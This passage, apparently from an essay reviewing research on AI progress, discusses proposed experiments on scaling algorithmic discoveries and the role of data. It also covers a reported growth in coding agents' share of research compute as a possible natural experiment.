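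Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done a version of the data experiment with small models. Checking the result at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. Existing records could provide cheaper evidence. They might show whether discoveries come mostly from companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

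According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth may serve as a natural experiment. If AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, algorithmic efficiency should have started to improve noticeably faster. To interpret the result, outsiders would need to know the initial share, how much experiment compute grew over the same months, and how fast efficiency was improving before and after the agents' share grew.
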